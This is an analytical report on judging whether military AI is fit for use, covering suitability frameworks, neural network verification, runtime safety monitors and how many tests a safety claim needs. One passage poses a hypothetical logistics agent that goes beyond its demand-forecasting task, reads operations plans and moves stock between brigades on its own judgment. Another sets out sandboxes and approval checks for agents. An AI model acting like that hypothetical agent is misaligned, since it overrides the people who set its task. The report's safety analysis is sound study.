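*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for commanders who do not know how their software works internally. The framework, by researchers at New York University and Georgetown, covers only decision support. Its questions concern scope, data and human-machine interaction.

Scope is what a system is and isn't meant to do. A tool that works out which ground a sniper could see from a given point has a narrow scope, which makes it easy to test and hard to misuse. Chatbots at the other extreme identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send orders to uncrewed vehicles. A user who gets good answers about terrain may then ask the same chatbot what the enemy intends, although nobody has tested it for that.

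The framework's most important distinction is between predicting physical processes and predicting people. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows known physical laws and engineers can check the calculation against test flights. Weather also follows physical laws, and meteorologists have enormous amounts of data about it, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. An uprising is far harder to forecast because there are at most hundreds of past examples, and software can infer people's intentions only from what they say and do. Even with unlimited data, some uncertainty would remain because the outcome depends partly on chance.

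The distinction is less sharp in practice. Probasco and colleagues mention models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that worked well until the 2020 pandemic changed people's habits. People can be quite predictable while they follow a routine, but the forecasts fail when the routine breaks. An army's fuel consumption during an exercise is probably easier to forecast than the path of a storm two weeks ahead, but its consumption during an offensive may not be.

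The framework's data criterion is whether the training data support the system's conclusions. One busy sensor can supply most of the data on a region, which skews the results. An enemy also hides its rarest and most valuable weapons, so the data contain the fewest examples of the weapons that matter most.

Human-machine interaction includes how the system presents its results. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that reports that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The second wording is better because it shows where the number comes from, but readers also need the number of cases. If there were only 10 cases and unrest followed in 9, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56 per cent to almost 100.

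Requiring a person to make the final decision does not settle this part of the assessment. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such systems shape the choice before a person sees it. For example, an officer choosing between three proposed plans may never learn that the software discarded a fourth. The paper also argues that people under time pressure can hardly verify the recommendations.

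CSET's 2025 version of the framework, *AI for Military Decision Making*, keeps the same three areas. It adds confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) to the list of human weaknesses, and recommends that units recertify regularly on the systems they use.

### Eight tasks compared

The next table applies the three frameworks to eight tasks. Goldfarb and Lindsay classify logistics, intelligence, planning and command. Walsh and colleagues rate Tomahawk planning, the US Army's decision process and nuclear retargeting, which resemble three of the tasks. The other entries are inferences from the criteria.

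| Task | Goldfarb and Lindsay | Walsh and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecasting | Automation advantage | Slow, fairly low risk; needs learning when the fleet's use changes | Suitable if the records are good |
| Image triage | Human-machine teaming | Clutter and camouflage; needs robustness | Suitable in the regions tested |
| Route planning | Automation advantage where maps are good | Mostly low ratings, but scarce data | Suitable for fuel and terrain, doubtful for ambushes |
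| Missile interception | Automation advantage for familiar missiles, automation risk for new ones | Extreme tempo and risk; needs soundness and assuredness | Suitable for predicting the trajectory; automatic firing is outside the framework |
| Terminal guidance against a vehicle | Automation risk | High tempo, clutter and risk; needs robustness and assuredness | Outside the framework |
| Nomination of persons as targets | Human advantage, or automation risk if a fixed rule defines a target | Unclear goals, incomplete information, high risk; needs nearly every capability | Prediction about people; needs additional scrutiny |
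| Advice on courses of action | Human-machine teaming | Slow, but changeable, noisy and short of data | Suitable for checking fuel and timing, doubtful for the enemy's reaction |
| Nuclear release | Human advantage | Highest possible risk, rapid change | Prediction about people with hardly any relevant data |

The three frameworks give the same results for spare parts and nuclear release. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three frameworks give great weight to the availability of data.

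The frameworks diverge on missile interception, partly because they treat consequences differently. Goldfarb and Lindsay's two properties leave out the size of the harm, so a parts sorter and an air defence battery can fall in the same category. Walsh and colleagues include risk as one of ten characteristics. The two-by-two grid of predictability and reversibility separates these cases better. Interception also falls on both sides of the distinction between physics and people. Physical laws determine where a radar track is going, but whether it is a missile or an off-course airliner depends partly on what a pilot is doing. Good evidence that a system can predict trajectories therefore doesn't show that it can identify what it is tracking.

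Terminal guidance steers a weapon in its last seconds. Probasco and colleagues exclude it because no person is using its output to make a decision. Walsh and colleagues consider their method applicable beyond command and control, so it can at least describe the difficulties of terminal guidance. Which of Goldfarb and Lindsay's categories applies depends on how narrowly someone defines the task. Suppose an operator marks a vehicle and the missile keeps its camera on it for three seconds. The missile has a clear picture from a moment earlier, which is good data for a simple goal. If smoke hides the vehicle and the missile must find it again among four others, it may have little useful data, and the same guidance software then falls into the category of automation risk.

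The disagreement about nominating people as targets is more serious. It is difficult to judge whether a man who carries messages for an armed group is a lawful target and worth attacking. A headquarters can make that judgment look defined by writing a rule, such as nominating anyone whose score exceeds 80. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, the task then moves from human advantage to automation risk, although nobody has learned anything more about the man. The rule doesn't change the assessment under the CSET framework, because the software is still inferring a person's role from indirect signs. The CSET framework handles this case better. An assessor using Goldfarb and Lindsay's framework would have to ask who defined the judgment and whether the definition is sound.

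The frameworks disagree about advice on courses of action because such advice involves both checking whether a plan is feasible and predicting what the enemy will do. Software can check whether a brigade has enough fuel to reach a river by noon and whether the bridge can bear its tanks. It has far less basis for predicting whether the enemy will defend the far bank. Goldfarb and Lindsay's category of teaming covers both tasks but doesn't help a staff tell which part of the advice to distrust. A staff could use the software to check feasibility and either leave its forecasts of the enemy out of the comparison between plans or present them separately, with the cases they are based on.

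### From suitability to safety

None of the frameworks limits the probability of harm, so none can guarantee safety. "Automation advantage" is compatible with an error rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000, and that difference could decide whether a forecast about a bolt in an aircraft engine is safe to use. Walsh and colleagues don't present their scores as a substitute for testing. They match a problem to a method in the third of their five steps, then choose measures and test the system in the last two.

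The classifications can still save effort. A team with money for one serious trial would do better to spend it on image triage than on forecasting uprisings, because analysts can check the images, while few new uprisings will occur to test the forecasts against. But nobody appears to have tested whether AI fails less often in service on the tasks ranked as suitable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's 2026 study does not test this, because the systems in its two cases do not yet exist.

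Most agentic systems, which choose their own steps, tools and information, are newer than these frameworks. The ten AI methods that Walsh and colleagues rated include a chess program and several planning techniques, but no large language model. Probasco and colleagues do discuss language models and warn about their loose scope. Still, all three frameworks assess a task that people have defined beforehand, and an agent can go beyond that task. Suppose an agent assigned to forecast demand for tank engines finds the operations plans on the same network, infers which brigade will attack, and moves stock to that brigade from another. Its work began as logistics and now includes intelligence and planning. It has also judged that one brigade's shortage matters less than another's, although nobody defined that judgment for it.

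In Georgia Tech's announcement of the 2022 article, Lindsay asks when people will automate judgment and whether parts of it are hard to automate. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur in command decisions. If that happens, assessors will have to classify every tool and data source an AI agent can access, and block the ones that belong to another task.

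In *Fighting with Data*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) proposes the most substantial recent alternative. He accepts past reliability as a basis for trusting a classifier, because an operator can look at the sensor data and see whether the object is a tank. Plans and forecasts of enemy intent can't be checked this way in advance, and often can't be checked clearly afterwards, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. He also rejects trusting outputs because they agree with a commander's experience, since this can reinforce the commander's biases.

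He therefore assesses how well people, software and data together fit their surroundings. In his opening example, a model flags armoured vehicles that are too far apart for defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defence, and search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. Representational fit concerns whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, here by revealing the odd spacing. Inferential fit concerns whether it helps people form and refine plausible explanations. Adaptive fit concerns whether feedback improves their decisions over time.

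These measures cover cases where accurate software leaves a staff with a worse understanding of the battle, which the older frameworks largely miss. They do not guarantee safety. A staff can reason well from a good picture of the battle and still attack the wrong convoy, and a high rating for fit would not show how often that happens. Adaptive fit also requires repeated decisions whose results become known. A resupply staff gets such feedback every day, but people who advise on nuclear release would get almost none.

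## Mathematical proof and automatic safety limits

These frameworks lack a firm limit on what a system will do, which a mathematical proof can supply. In formal verification, engineers prove properties of the learned program itself. In runtime assurance, they add a simple, verified monitor that overrides the unproven program before it exceeds safe limits.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

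Much learned software is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Training sets the strength of the connections between the units. A proof about a network covers every input in a defined region, so the claim has the form

for every x in X, P(f(x)) is true

where f is the network, X the set of inputs and P the property its output must have. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, the verification software searches X for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it can show that there is none, it has proved the property.

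The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. They explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system recommends the option with the lowest score.

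Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified prototypes of these networks. One property, in words, is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards ours, the network never chooses "clear of conflict". In symbols:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores

Here ρ is the distance to the other aircraft in feet, θ is its direction and ψ is its heading relative to ours, both in radians, and v₁ and v₂ are our speed and its speed in feet per second. The team tested the property on 42 of the networks and proved it for all 42 in just under eight hours of computing.

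The networks' 300 hidden units make the proof difficult. Each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If each unit's case were fixed, the software would have only linear equations and inequalities to solve, but with two cases per unit there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of this work by putting off the choice for each unit. After it had tried both cases for about a tenth of the units, the limits it had calculated often determined the case for all the others.

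The other results were mixed. On one property the software ran out of time for 4 of the 45 networks. On another it found an input for which the network contradicted the original table, confirming a fault that simulations had shown. A third property failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, which meant that the requirement was poor and the failures did not show the networks to be dangerous.

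The successful proof rules out a false "clear of conflict", but it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. Under its conditions the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, would move our aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of how the aircraft move. They also note that their software rounds its numbers, so its results are not yet fully guaranteed.

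### How large a network engineers can verify

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. But the classifier accounts for only 18 of the problems, and some of those change only a single pixel.

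The size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. In one set of problems, one classifier trained specially to be verifiable correctly labels 83.5 per cent of a standard collection of small photographs. For 66 per cent, a verifier could prove that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8 levels, the two figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Mud or a camouflage net changes a picture far more than that. Another set of problems, on robot vision, concerns camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

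Language models are even further from being verifiable. Most use a design called the transformer, which is hard to verify. For this reason, the designers of one set of problems in the competition kept its two image-classifying transformers below 80,000 parameters each. Large language models have billions of parameters. Faster computers alone will not solve this problem. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), any verifier that always reaches an answer needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of units.

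Faster tools calculate only rough limits, so they sometimes return "unknown". Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results. The output is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. A crude tool that does not track how the sum and the difference are related can only show that the output lies between −4 and 4. If the safety limit is 3, the network is safe but the tool cannot prove it.

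Verification tools also contain errors. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers want every tool eventually to produce a proof that other software can check. A proof about the idealised mathematics also may not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft, because the program rounds its numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examined tools that check the program itself, and found that networks of 64 to 512 units were at the limit of what they could handle.

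For now, proof suits small networks with a few measured inputs. Some of these do military work other than flying. The competition includes networks from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One property to check is whether the estimate stays stable when some sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. A maintenance unit could use such a proof, though it would not show that the original estimate was right.

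### Runtime assurance step by step

Engineers who cannot verify a network can still limit what it does. A runtime assurance system works as follows:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a large neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor uses trusted sensors to calculate where the action could lead.
3. A switching rule lets the action through only if a backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.
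4. If not, the verified backup takes over, for instance by braking, until there is enough room to return control.

A situation is recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its limits from that point on. If the system starts in a recoverable situation, it never leaves its limits, because every action that the monitor allows or the backup takes leads to another recoverable situation. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so the controller's size makes no difference.

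Suppose a driverless lorry must not hit a depot fence. It travels at no more than 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks its position every half second, during which it can travel 5 metres, and the position may be wrong by 2 metres. The backup must therefore start braking when the fence appears to be 17 metres away. If the brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared on ice, the lorry needs 25 metres and will hit the fence, even though the mathematics is correct, because the assumption about the brakes is false.

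### The F-16's automatic recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter, in service since 2014, applies this design with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become disoriented and fly into the ground.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding the ground third. They put the system's purpose last because a system that caused crashes would be worse than none, and pilots would switch off one that kept interrupting low flying. They therefore accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes.

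The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with an onboard digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). The pilot can override it.

A simplified calculation shows why it can wait so long. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second. It loses 100 metres while it rolls upright for one second. It then pulls up along a curve with a radius of about

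speed² ÷ (4 × gravity) = 200² ÷ (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres

and loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres. With a margin of 50 metres, the recovery has to begin about 290 metres above the ground, less than three seconds before impact. In a 60-degree dive it would have to begin at about 730 metres.

By the early 2020s, official tallies credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. To calculate a success rate, analysts would also need to know how many crashes the system failed to prevent and how many dives pilots would have recovered from anyway.

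The system's record is good evidence that an automatic override can work on a fast aircraft in military service, but it is not evidence that a neural network can fly safely, because the system does not learn from data. The same kind of monitor can protect AI-flown test aircraft, because its calculation does not depend on whether a person or an AI is flying.

But the record may not carry over to an AI pilot that behaves very differently. Suppose the recovery fails once in 1,000 activations. If human pilots trigger it twice a year across the fleet, the fleet can expect one failure in 500 years. If AI pilots fly so close to the limit that they trigger it 2,000 times a year, the fleet can expect two failures a year. Engineers could reduce the risk with a wider margin, since unnecessary recoveries would not annoy a human pilot, but the aircraft could not then fly as low.

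### Tasks without a safe fallback

Runtime assurance needs a backup action that is safe whenever the monitor might trigger it. For an aircraft near the ground, climbing or flying level is often safe. A lorry can safely stop in a depot, but stopping may be the worst choice on a road under fire.

Missile defence has no such action. Holding fire can kill the ship's crew if the object on the radar is a missile, and firing can kill passengers if it is an airliner, so the proof has no recoverable situation to start from.

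Engineers can still verify parts of such a system. They might prove that the launcher never fires into a sector that contains a known friendly aircraft, or that it stops after four shots until a person renews its permission. These limits reduce the harm from wrong shots, but not from missiles that get through. The decision to fire depends on how likely the object is to be a missile, and estimating that probability requires statistical evidence.

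For slower tasks, the fallback is usually the old way of working. If a monitor rejects an order from the spare-parts software, the depot can repeat last month's order. If software produces a plan that breaks a fuel limit, the staff can plan by hand. This works only while the staff still have the time and skill to do the work, so an army that dismisses its planners loses the fallback its safety claim depends on.

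### Requirements that nobody can write as a formula

"Do not fly into the ground" is easy to express mathematically as a requirement that the aircraft's height stay greater than the height of the terrain below it. Instruments and maps can supply both heights. But "combatant" and "proportionate" have no agreed formal definition, and judging proportionality means weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, which have no common unit.

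A programmer can replace the legal test with a numerical limit, such as "expected civilian deaths must not exceed 5", and prove that the software applies it correctly. The proof would not show that the attack was lawful or that the estimate of deaths was sound.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has encountered this problem in CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with logical reasoning. The programme manager's briefing, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), gives "don't target if too close to school bus" as an example of a built-in rule. Suppose engineers define "too close" as 200 metres. They can prove that the software applies the rule to every bus on its list, but the list comes from a classifier. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a lorry, the software can approve a strike within 200 metres of that bus while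 applying the rule correctly to every bus on the list.

DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) includes a harder question, about how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before an attack target may include a school bus. The agency replied that the programme focuses on conclusions that come with probabilities and information about them, such as upper and lower bounds. It gave no threshold. That is reasonable for a research programme, because the threshold is a legal and moral judgment, but somebody has to choose one before engineers can verify that a weapon respects it.

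Limits on place, time, speed and number of shots don't require the software to recognise a combatant, so a proof that a weapon never fires outside a marked stretch of sea can be useful even if nobody can define a lawful target. People then have to make sure that no civilian vessels are inside that area.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend such guarantees to advanced AI in general. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as critical infrastructure, its developers should have to meet the same high safety standards as infrastructure engineers. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. In the simple case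 of the lorry in the depot, the braking formula is the world model, the fence is the specification, and the argument about recoverable situations is the proof.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and models, while the threats people worry about most occur in a physical world too complex to model and measure well enough. Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact. The lorry's monitor doesn't need the true position, only a reading known to be within 2 metres of it.

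The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can state bounds that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. For flight and braking, engineers often can. For software that advises on a crisis, the world model would have to include the other government's reaction. A narrow bound on that reaction could be wrong, and one wide enough to cover everything the government might do would rule out almost every action. Probasco and colleagues distinguished between predicting physical processes and predicting people in decision support, and the same distinction applies to proof.

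The proposal has a better answer to the problem of scale, which is to verify what a huge model produces instead of the model itself. A language model could write a small flight controller together with a proof that it respects a boundary, and a simple program could check the proof. There is some evidence that AI can help with this kind of work. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, a tool built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 solved problems. Such help makes proofs easier to produce, but it does not establish that the world model is accurate.

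### What DARPA is seeking

DARPA began its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme because methods for guaranteeing what AI can do "do not currently exist", according to its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024). The programme concerns generative AI, including language models. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, argues in DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) that quizzing a model is not enough, because it may answer differently when someone rewords the question. He wants mathematics that predicts how well a model will do on questions outside the test.

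AIQ's first target is to predict a model's test results to within 5 per cent. That would be useful to a buyer, but it is a loose standard for safety. If a model gets 98 per cent of answers right, a prediction of 94 per cent would meet the target, although the predicted error rate of 6 per cent would be three times the actual rate. Even an accurate prediction of the average would not show which answers are wrong.

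The call for proposals planned two 18-month phases, with January 2025 as the start date for budgeting. The published output includes Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), which describes MAGNET, a testing toolkit that the company is developing under a 3.7 million dollar contract to check other teams' theories against real models. A related workshop paper proposes "evaluation cards" that record what a developer claims and under which constraints. Both are ways to test a guarantee, and Kitware does not report any guarantee that has passed.

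CLARA is newer, and DARPA (2026) moved its planned start to 22 June 2026. The first phase is to last 15 months, so validated results are unlikely before late 2027. Teams must build systems that automatically prove every conclusion and make no more errors than existing systems. On its *CLARA* page, DARPA criticises the common practice of attaching logical reasoning to a finished learning system, and it aims to build the logic into the learning itself. For safety limits, however, a separate monitor has an advantage. If an enemy corrupts the data that a network learns from, a monitor with its own sensors can still stop the aircraft at the boundary.

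The third effort, AI Forge, has a research agenda but has not yet reported results. DARPA's 2026 *AI Forge* report sets out 15 research challenges in understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack. It grew out of a January workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The US National Science Foundation, a partner, announced that a forum to fund and guide the university projects would launch in summer 2026.

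One of the challenges would extend runtime assurance to agentic systems. The report calls for a sandbox, a closed environment that provably limits what an agent can do and which information it can pass on. Checking every action first could make the agent too slow, so the report suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions. Suppose a logistics agent performs 1,000 actions a minute and each check takes a tenth of a second. Checking them all in sequence would take 100 seconds for every minute of work, but checking only the 20 that move stock would take 2 seconds. The guarantee would then depend on whether someone had correctly identified which actions are high-stakes, since a database query that looks harmless could reveal which brigade is about to attack.

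## How many tests a safety claim needs

Nobody can specify some tasks, such as identifying hostile radar tracks, precisely enough for a proof, so engineers need a statistical bound on the failure rate. The number of trials required grows quickly as the bound becomes stricter, and for several military tasks nobody can collect enough.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and that no trial affects another. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers find the value of p at which a run without failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

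(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per trial, p, is below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim less than one failure in 1,000, and about 3 million to claim less than one in a million.

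Good systems often fail this test. Software that errs once in 3,000 trials has a third of the error rate the first claim allows, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would have to err only about once in 58,000 trials.

Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure. The condition then becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

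where the second term is the probability of exactly one failure. The solution is n ≈ 4.7/p, or about 4,700 trials for a claim of one in 1,000. Two failures raise it to about 6.3/p. Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure and only then extend the test to 4,700, they will accept a system that fails once in 1,000 about 8 per cent of the time, not 5.

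Developers usually want to repair the fault behind a failure, but the repair may introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Much of the testing therefore has to start again.

### One failure in a billion hours

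A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, that a system fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and test budgets rarely allow more than 10 copies.

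Predicting reliability from the faults that developers find and repair doesn't shorten testing enough. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent errors show up first, and the remaining ones can cause errors very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

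The same problem affects driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. But reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show in two months that its injury rate was no higher, if it caused no injuries in that time. Tests can therefore establish the rate of frequent, milder errors long before that of rare, deadly ones.

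### Using evidence from before the tests

These calculations leave out what was known about the system before the first trial. In practice, engineers have already studied its design, verified some of its parts and built similar systems. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with the test results. An assessor uses the evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities after the trials.

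Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of detailed beliefs that is compatible with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to driverless cars. Their assessor has a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε. For 95 per cent confidence in a looser limit p, the required number of trials without a failure is approximately

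n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 comes from 95 per cent confidence, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that they are at least as safe. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

Suppose testers want to show that a classifier's error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, and its developers aimed for 1 in 100,000. If the testers are already 90 per cent confident that the classifier meets the developers' target, they need about 750 trials instead of 3,000. At 50 per cent they still need almost 3,000, and at 10 per cent they need about 5,200. At 95 per cent they need none, so the prior confidence needs as much scrutiny as the tests.

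One possible source of confidence is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts with no knowledge of how often a development method succeeds. After n successes in n projects, the assessor's confidence in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects would justify 90 per cent confidence, but only if the new system resembles the old ones, and there is no measure of similarity between software projects. A company that has built eight flight controllers has little relevant experience with a program that recognises lorries. Zhao and colleagues look instead to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. This source of confidence is not available for a weapon without a safe fallback.

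Without other prior evidence, the method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however many trials succeed. After a failure, it also requires more testing than the ordinary calculation does. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the cars would need to drive 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the 4.7/p formula.

### Rare targets

A classifier can miss targets or raise false alarms, and testers need enough trials to measure the rate of each. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 objects are military. A classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity flags 95 of the 100 military objects. If its specificity is also 95 per cent, it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilian objects, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct.

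The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common the targets are, even though the classifier's two error rates stay the same:

| Military share of 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4,750 | 250 | 95 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 95 | 495 | 16 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | About 10 | About 500 | 2 per cent |

Developers often test on collections with equal numbers of military and civilian objects, because that gives them enough examples of both. A buyer who reads "95 per cent of alarms correct" in such a test will be badly misled about a district where military vehicles are rare. Overall accuracy is also misleading. Where 1 per cent of objects are military, a program that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate, while the classifier is only 95 per cent accurate.

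To make 95 per cent of the alarms in that district correct, developers would have to reduce the false alarms from 495 to 5, or about 1 in 2,000 civilian objects. To show that the program achieves this rate, testers would have to run it on roughly 6,000 civilian objects without a false alarm. To show that it also misses fewer than 1 in 100 military objects, they would have to run it on 300 military objects without a miss. If they sampled objects at random from the district, they would have to examine about 30,000 to find that many.

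Records from actual use often count failures without giving their type. For a targeting tool, four errors in 50,000 decisions could mean four overlooked launchers or four buses marked for attack. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a program that decides when to intervene in a driverless car's driving. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

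### Trials that repeat one another

The 3/n formula requires independent trials, but images and engagements come in clusters. Suppose a drone films a valley on 10 flights and testers take 300 frames from each. They may count 3,000 trials, but if the frames from each flight are nearly identical, the evidence is closer to that of 10 trials. Ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 26 per cent.

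A long run of successful tests can lower an assessor's confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case. Successful tests raise confidence at first, but after enough of them confidence falls, because the tests may be too easy or the checking procedure may overlook failures.

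In a simplified example, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a program fails about once in 100,000 trials. The other 1 per cent is the chance that the program is much worse and the tests cannot reveal its failures. A program of the expected quality should fail about ten times in a million trials, and the chance that it would not fail at all is about 1 in 22,000. Tests that cannot reveal failures would always show none, so an assessor who sees no failures in a million trials should strongly suspect the tests.

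In Salako and Zhao's analysis, confidence does not eventually fall if the assessor has good reason to believe that the program may contain no faults. That belief is plausible for a simple program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but they don't consider it plausible for driverless cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. Military image classifiers rely on it too, so their testers should insert known difficult cases to check that the test can detect an error.

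### New conditions and deliberate attacks

A bound also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but armies change the software and the place where they use it. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra driving such a change would require for cars that had already driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old one, the cars need another 19 million miles without a death. At 80 per cent confidence, they need another 170 million, more than in the original test. A developer who updates a targeting model every month could therefore spend more time testing each version than it spends in service.

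Simulation can produce rare conditions much faster than they occur in the real world. One technique, importance sampling, presents difficult cases more often than they occur in reality, then gives them less weight in the result to correct for this. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers have applied it to driverless cars, but that such techniques typically need detailed data or validated simulation models.

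Suppose smoke and a decoy occur together in 1 of 10,000 engagements. Testers simulate 3,000 engagements with both and see no failures, so the failure rate in that condition is below 1 in 1,000. The condition therefore adds less than 1 in 10 million to the overall failure rate. Random testing would need about 30 million engagements to encounter the combination 3,000 times. The smaller test is valid only if the simulation of smoke is accurate and the combination is as rare as estimated.

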